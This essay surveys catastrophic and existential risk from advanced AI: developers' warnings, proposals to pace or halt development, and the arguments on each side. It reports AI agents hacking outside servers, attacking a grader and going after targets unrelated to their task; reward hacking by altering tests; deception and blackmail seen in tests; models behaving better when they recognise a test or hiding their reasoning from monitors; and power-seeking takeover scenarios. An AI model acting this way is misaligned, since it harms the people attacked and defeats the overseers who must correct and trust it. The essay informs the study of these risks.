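# Catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI: the developers' own warnings and the case for acting now

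## The argument and the terms it uses

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of systems that society depends on. Existential risk from AI is the risk that they cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People worried about these risks before the technology existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people, and less than ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

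The same warning now comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory understands how to control and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed loss of control and bioterrorism among the dangers of the technology Anthropic sells, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Both companies are still developing AI. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic released its newest models in November 2026. Amodei's explanation is that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Outsiders can find it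 bizarre that companies build what they warn about. The news site Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### The argument in four steps

Those who want governments and companies to act on the warnings can put their case like this:

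1. Advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe.
2. The people who build it say so, and they are well placed to know.
3. Action now would lower the chance, and later action may come too late.
4. Inaction therefore wrongs both the living and future generations.

The builders' testimony in step 2 supports the claim about danger in step 1, but the argument could work without it. Even if every warning turned out to be marketing, incidents and laboratory tests might still show a substantial chance of catastrophe. The moral conclusion in step 4 needs two premises that are not on the list. The first is that people could prevent the harm without sacrificing more than one could fairly ask of them, because otherwise failing to prevent it wrongs no one. Slowing AI does involve a sacrifice, since sick people would wait longer for any cures it brings. The second premise is that people can wrong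 someone who does not yet exist.

Some people at AI companies have put numbers on the "substantial" risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Axios reported. Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader and vaguer outcome. Both figures are personal judgments about something with no track record, and neither comes from a model that others could check. Journalists who asked how reasonable the fears are, in an account carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, answered "No one knows." The estimates matter because even a small reduction in the risk could save many lives. About eight billion people are alive, so a measure that cut a 10% chance of extinction by a tenth, to 9%, would save 80 million lives on average, before counting anyone born later. Advocates of action therefore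 do not have to show that catastrophe is likely. But the result depends on the initial estimate. If the true chance were one in a million, cutting it by a tenth would save 800 lives on average.

The main positions diverge at different steps of the argument. Amodei and Pachocki accept that the danger is real and that acting now would reduce it. They think the action in step 3 should be pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, where a pause means halting the development of more capable AI for a period or until conditions are met. He also objects to treating the chance of catastrophe as fixed, like a roll of dice, because he thinks it depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern those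 companies.

Campaigners for a halt accept all four steps but draw a stronger conclusion. They doubt that anyone can make the most advanced systems safe while racing to build them, so they consider only a pause or a ban adequate. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Critics who consider the danger overstated or misplaced dispute the probability in step 1, the credibility of the builders in step 2, or both. Some of them still want strong regulation. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes harm more likely, and says a race among unencumbered companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects to who gets to decide, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief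 executive proposed rules for the whole industry.

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still disagree about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Amodei thinks that proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on safety research with current models, could greatly reduce the risk.

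The moral conclusion is also disputed. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that people who may never be born can have claims on anyone, and others accept such claims but give them less weight than the needs of living people.

### What could go wrong

A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it. An engineered virus that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Extinction is the obvious example of an existential catastrophe. Another would be a world in which people survive indefinitely under AI systems that they cannot remove and that leave them no say in what happens next. The distinction matters most for future generations, because an ordinary catastrophe harms some of them, while an existential one deprives all of them of a future worth having, or of any existence.

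Misuse and loss of control differ in whose purpose the harm serves. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack aimed at about 30 companies and government agencies. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This would happen if, for example, a system copied itself to computers its developer could not trace and kept working after the developer switched off the original.

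Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it. A temporary breakout does not qualify, even a serious one. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, but people noticed and regained control. Such an incident may still be good evidence about what more capable systems would do.

Most fears of losing control of AI stem from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Much misalignment is harmless or merely annoying. A chatbot that flatters users who want honest criticism is misaligned, for example, but its developer can retrain it or turn it off. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment that developers want. Goal alignment means that a system tries to do the task it has been given. Value alignment means that it holds to principles such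 as honesty even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar, and whether or not it believes people are watching. A system could have strong goal alignment but little value alignment, in which case it would do almost anything to finish its task.

These categories overlap. If a small group used AI to seize power permanently, that would be misuse, and the result could be existential even though the AI followed its instructions. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named authoritarian governments, and then AI companies themselves, as sources of danger. Misuse may also lead to loss of control. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent trained to do harm would probably go beyond what its operator intended.

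### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights but do not choose the weights themselves.

Training begins with pretraining. For a language model, the program takes a passage of text and has the network assign a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It compares these predictions with the actual text, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that take weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over up to trillions of examples. The network comes to represent the rules of grammar and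 the facts of chemistry, without anyone entering them, because doing so improves its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

Developers then refine the base model, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a person or another program scores the attempts, based on what people prefer or on automatic checks such as whether code runs or a sum is right. The training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This training has produced models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read what a model writes before it acts, to detect bad intentions or errors. OpenAI tries not to score the reasoning itself, because a model penalised for its reasoning could learn to hide it. Pachocki nonetheless reports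 that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out.

Finally, developers connect the model to tools, which turns it into an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using computers, tools or other models. Software around the model gives it a goal and carries out the action it selects, such as a web search or a computer command. The software then returns the result to the model, which selects another action, and this loop can run for hours. A mistake can now have effects without a person reading the model's output first.

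This way of building AI explains why developers can be surprised by their own products. When an ordinary program misbehaves, an engineer can look for the faulty line and rewrite it. A neural network has no line of code that an engineer could rewrite to make it honest, because its behaviour emerges from billions of weights acting together, and researchers only partly understand how. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

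Rewards are also imprecise. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A model can earn the reward by fixing the fault or by altering the tests, and unless the grader detects the difference, training reinforces both behaviours equally. Even a well-designed reward covers only situations that come up in training. Pachocki regards this as the basic difficulty of alignment, because as models grow more capable, people give them work that is less and less like their training tasks, and it is hard to predict how they will behave. Misalignment can therefore arise even if nobody wanted it or was especially careless.

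### What AI can do in December 2026

AI models now write most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Their most striking results are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes it as the most famous open problem in the field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and several independent checking programs have confirmed it, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In tests before its release that month, Anthropic's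 newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, the company wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic sells the model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos for legitimate work in those fields.

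AI models perform worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave them tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI, and presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also often need help with long tasks. OpenAI said in September that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its research agents between four and eight hours (Fortune, 2026). Today's models are thus well short of superintelligence, but a system can still be dangerous if it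 beats people at enough of the things that matter.

The developers worry most about AI's ability to do AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that each advance helps produce the next. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Ben Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), points out that the main figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted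 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can say with some confidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not by how much.

The "advanced AI" in this argument is mostly AI that nobody has built yet, and when it arrives depends heavily on how fast present models help to build it. The argument does not imply that the models of 2026 are themselves likely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

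## The developers' position: keep building, but more slowly

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised it. The statement contained no proposal, so people who wanted a ban and people who wanted a little more safety research could both sign it. Over the next three years the developers' requests became much more specific, and by the autumn of 2026 several developers wanted to slow down, though no company proposed to stop.

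### From one sentence to a plan

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned about what he calls "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer, and its developer could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. He asked readers to imagine fifty million such geniuses appearing in one new country around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator could use them to dominate everyone else.

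His requests were modest by comparison. He wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents, along with controls on selling advanced chips to authoritarian states. He thought stricter rules should wait until there was better evidence.

By June Amodei believed the evidence had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and asked for rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more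 like nuclear material than aircraft, and that even these rules might then be too weak.

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down because competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone at once. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

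On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Fist and Khan, in *should we pace ai self improvement*, later counted more than 1,300 signers. Many were senior, including Amodei and Pachocki, as well as Meta AI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief science officer, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter from their official accounts.

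Some signers added blunter comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no participant would leave on its own. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to become mandatory conditions for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

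Six days later Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. On 23 September developers took their warnings to the UN Security Council. In November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation, which included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

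### Why the developers are worried

The developers' reasoning begins with how they make models. Training produces a model's behaviour without any engineer writing it down, so developers have to study the finished model to find out what it will do. Pachocki compares this to neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the network, but nobody can fully describe how the whole works. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people find it harder to assess a system that surpasses them in more and more areas.

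Developers therefore cannot simply check whether a model has good values. They have to train it in some situations and hope that the lessons carry over to others. Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is enough for an assistant that gets clear instructions and frequent correction. But an agent that works alone for days will meet situations that its instructions do not cover, and its behaviour then depends on value alignment, meaning its principles.

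Pachocki describes two ways of instilling such principles, and neither is reliable. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, they still followed a rule they had learned against manipulating people into giving them access, but they did not apply the spirit of that rule to the computers they attacked.

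The other method relies on what a model has already learned from human writing, which contains many examples of decent behaviour. Developers can choose further training material that brings out this behaviour. The method can fail when the model is then trained intensively on very hard tasks. Its reasoning can still sound principled while justifying whatever achieves the goal, much as people rationalise. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

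Amodei shares the worry but rejects a well-known argument for the much stronger conclusion that a sufficiently capable system will end up taking power from humanity. According to that argument, a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek it. In his January essay, Amodei objects that the argument rests on hidden assumptions. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from their training text.

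This only partly reassures Amodei, since strange personalities can be dangerous too. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude from arguments about animal welfare that humanity deserves to die. Models have already shown obsessions, deception and blackmail in tests. He expects some of future models' odd behaviours to persist, and some of those to be destructive. He considers catastrophic misalignment a real risk, but not an inevitable one, or even a probable one judging from theory alone. His belief that careful work can prevent it depends on this view, and someone who accepts the argument from power-seeking has much less reason to share that belief.

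Amodei doubts the common argument that many AI systems could keep one another in check as people do, because AI systems differ from each other far less than people do. Developers use similar training methods, and most systems may derive from a few base models, so the same flaw could appear in many of them at once. He is also wary of relying on pre-release tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

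If training is unreliable, developers need a way to catch its failures. Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment arguably more important than the alignment techniques themselves, because there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training in new situations. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which is getting weaker, partly because newer models can increasingly do without written reasoning. Pachocki adds that an agent's reasoning now mixes with its messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and this training can also affect the reasoning they wanted to keep it away from. He also says newer models are better at controlling their own reasoning. He hopes to combine the written reasoning with monitors that read activity inside the network, but still expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI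 progress.

These problems would be less urgent if models improved slowly, because researchers could study each generation thoroughly before the next one arrived. But Amodei wrote in September that the field had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was starting to build AI, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. A less reliable model could then help build its successor before anyone had found its faults. Slowing down would give researchers more time to find them, but it does not by itself improve training or monitoring, so Amodei insists that companies must use the extra time well.

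The reasoning supports a narrower claim than some headlines suggest. It gives good grounds for thinking that if developers had a much more capable model next year, they could not vouch for its safety. It doesn't show whether that model would do something catastrophic, and the developers mostly say they don't know.

### Why they keep building

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has personal reasons to care. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Pachocki also hopes for new therapies and material abundance. If they are right, each year of delay means more people die of diseases that AI could have cured.

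A rough calculation shows how someone can believe this and still want to slow down. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that cures developed with AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths. Cutting the chance of human extinction by just under 0.4 percentage points would save the same number of people on average, counting only those alive today. So anyone who thinks that a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by more than that should accept the delay, however much they want the cures. The numbers are illustrative, but the calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk.

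Companies want to build quickly for defence as well as for the benefits. Pachocki considers defence the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models at speed. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time in which the best models can find and fix vulnerabilities in critical systems before attackers exploit them. He thinks people will later need powerful, well-aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent protection against threats such as engineered pathogens.

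This argument is strongest when defenders get a new model well before attackers do. It is weaker as a general case for speed, because each advance also adds to what defenders must prepare for once other developers catch up or someone steals the model. Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

Safety research is another reason to keep building. Past progress on alignment often came out of work that also made AI more capable. Pachocki's examples are training on human feedback, which was key to the early assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason in writing. He doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers will soon find a good theory of how training carries over to new situations. OpenAI therefore plans to build an automated AI researcher and use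 it for alignment research. The difficulty is that people would be relying on a system whose alignment they cannot fully check to help them check its successors. Pachocki proposes going step by step, making a documented case for the safety of each more capable system, while people stay involved in the research.

Developers also cite competition as a reason to keep building. In January Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. A careful company that withdrew would give up its influence and hardly delay the technology. Pachocki explains OpenAI's decisions similarly. He says the company concluded around 2017 that it needed far more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what AI would do to the world. He now gives the same reason for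 automating AI research, but stresses that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right choice for researchers collectively.

Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each would rather keep going than slow down alone. If that is right, a developer can sincerely regret the race and still take part in it. Each company can also use this reasoning to excuse its own part. The excuse is more persuasive from a company that has little effect on the race than from the leader, whose new models push everyone else to go faster.

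Anthropic's case for being in the lead, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", addresses this point. He argues that when a company builds carefully and still succeeds commercially, rivals see that this is possible and copy its practices. Many people, he writes, join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it has, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

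Some evidence suggests that companies imitate each other's safety measures. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said within hours that his company would do the same. But a promise to match a rival is easy to make, and imitation does not show that the practices are good enough, an objection Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, leading on safety does not justify the race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. That weakens the case for trying to be first, though Amodei maintains that the leader has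 more influence on its rivals.

Anthropic reduces the total risk only if its good example lowers risk by more than its contribution to the race raises it. The whole argument depends on this comparison, which nobody has managed to make. Amodei can point to particular practices that spread, and his critics can point to particular models that raised the competitive pressure, but the two effects have no common measure.

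The last reason is geopolitical. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his explanation that the Chinese projects would take the alignment risks American companies were trying to avoid and, if they got away with it, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-run drones.

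Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument vague. A country could have the best model and still lag in factories, energy or trained engineers, all of which it would need to turn software into military power. He also warns that China might attack Taiwan or American interests if it feared the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. His charge that Amodei expects AI to escape control everywhere except in China is less fair, because the passage he quotes covers both the case in which Chinese developers lose control and the one in which they keep it. But his question about what a "lead" consists of is a serious one for Amodei's position, because if democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, someone has to be able to measure it.

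### How Amodei changed his mind

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a real means of enforcement. He could imagine at most a "slight moderation", in which democracies would hold back authoritarian states for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines, then use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

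In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. He cited two recent developments, the acceleration of AI research by AI and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He attributed the small amount of damage to the agents' limited abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also urged all developers to act as if the incident had happened to them, because milder versions had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

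His position did change, but less than the two quotations suggest. In January he had already said that much stronger action might become necessary if evidence of imminent and concrete danger appeared, and he now believed that it had. He limited the slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead, which resembles the buffer he had described in January, and in November he still rejected a pause. His view changed most on how much slowing was needed and who should do it. The January plan mainly slowed authoritarian states, but in September he asked American companies to slow down too, starting with his own.

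Amodei answered only part of his earlier objection. Evaluators with the access of an employee could check whether American companies were keeping their promises, which gives coordination among those companies the enforcement it lacked. But they could not check a Chinese company that refused to admit them. Amodei proposed that democratic governments pursue global coordination "to the extent this is possible", and he acknowledged how hard it would be to verify compliance.

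In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei opposed a slowdown then and still thinks the pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, let alone deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 do show such behaviour, so researchers can examine it and test remedies.

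This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out other uses of the time. Governments could have spent those months setting up testing bodies or working out how to verify an agreement, and neither task required a model that could misbehave in ways worth studying. The employees who signed the July statement, Amodei among them, wrote that the world still lacked such tools. Amodei argued in June, however, that rules written before the dangers had taken shape would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could use up nearly all of the company's effort on things that turned out to matter little. This is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules early than against building institutions early.

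### Where the developers differ

In a short public reply to the September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He accepted that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Pachocki, his chief scientist, had given a stronger reason, writing that no laboratory could responsibly go on scaling at full speed for much longer, whatever the public thought of the companies.

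Pachocki and Amodei also have different priorities. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, and his essay does not mention China. Amodei treats an agreement with authoritarian states as the last and most doubtful step, and says democracies must keep their lead while they pursue it. A government could follow most of Pachocki's advice without treating AI as a contest between countries, but it could not follow Amodei's that way, because his relies on stricter chip controls as well as talks.

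Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, replied to the essay, "Dario is right". Two days later President Donald Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He had already said that pacing would give China an advantage. Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea against Trump. Their silence was a problem for the plan, because Amodei had said that some of the coordination between companies would need government support. By November the White House had moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. He noted that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

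Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed a preference for slower progress before Amodei did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. He also agreed with the September essay, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of DeepMind's parent company, has sounded more relaxed. In a podcast interview in June 2025, he called the underlying risk of catastrophe "pretty high" but said he was optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger became clear. On that view, people will respond in time without a deliberate slowdown. Amodei and Pachocki worry that by the time the danger is clear, AI may be improving too fast for a response to work.

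Meta's leadership has differed most from the other developers. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. He acknowledged new safety concerns and promised to be careful about which models Meta released for anyone to download, but he emphasized giving people as much power as possible. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. Amodei names him as someone who thinks this cannot happen because AI would have no source of dangerous impulses. But Shengjia Zhao, the current chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the July statement and warned in his comment of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

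## The case for stopping

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his plan for pacing, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the first post had 169 million views five days later. Coxon agrees with Amodei and Pachocki about the danger, but he thinks companies may have to stop making their models more capable for a time. Others who accept the warnings want a longer or stricter halt.

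### What Coxon and Christiano said

Coxon faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think they must build advanced AI first because no rival will be as careful. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call that work fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build advanced AI.

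He did not report any wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also told CNN current AI is not yet a threat to civilisation. His warning was therefore a prediction, and he had spent only a short time at one of the two companies. The warning carried more weight because people still at Anthropic agreed with him. Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

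Coxon wrote in his sixth post that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to "call for different conditions". These proposals partly answer Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon never told readers what to do about the danger, but Coxon did not say how long a ban should last or who would enforce it.

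Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the day after Coxon resigned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks that once AI can do all AI research, recursive self-improvement might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers would then have superintelligent systems, trained to get as much reward as possible, before anyone knew how to make them safe.

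By November he was more worried, partly because systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He told an interviewer that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The later figure is too imprecise to show how much his estimate had changed, and he had described the September numbers as subjective beliefs not based on a model.

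Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got far enough into both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their algorithmic work. If the companies kept improving their methods now and slowed down later for safety, a thief could take the methods and race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. This halt is narrower than a ban on more capable AI, and people who mainly want to stay ahead of China also have a reason to support it.

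### No known method, and perhaps no second try

The best-known argument for a complete halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began studying the dangers of superintelligence before any of today's frontier developers existed. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presented it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, assuming the builders use anything like present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) outlines the institute's reasoning.

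The case for stopping begins with the claim that AI will not stop improving at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best. A superintelligent system would also very likely pursue goals, since companies want agents that can finish long and difficult tasks. MIRI's researchers expect those goals to be the wrong ones. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals that produce the same behaviour during training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to like energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

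Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, summarises two further ideas that explain why wrong goals would be deadly. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, the argument Amodei rejects, is that power helps with almost any goal. People would be in the way of a system that sought power, or would be using things it could use.

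Amodei objects that real models have many humanlike motives. This weakens the certainty in the book's title more than the case for a halt. A system with many motives still needs resources, and nobody can yet choose which motives it acquires or check them reliably. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% can still conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until a method exists. Hubinger and Marks, who work on the problem at Anthropic, both say no such method exists.

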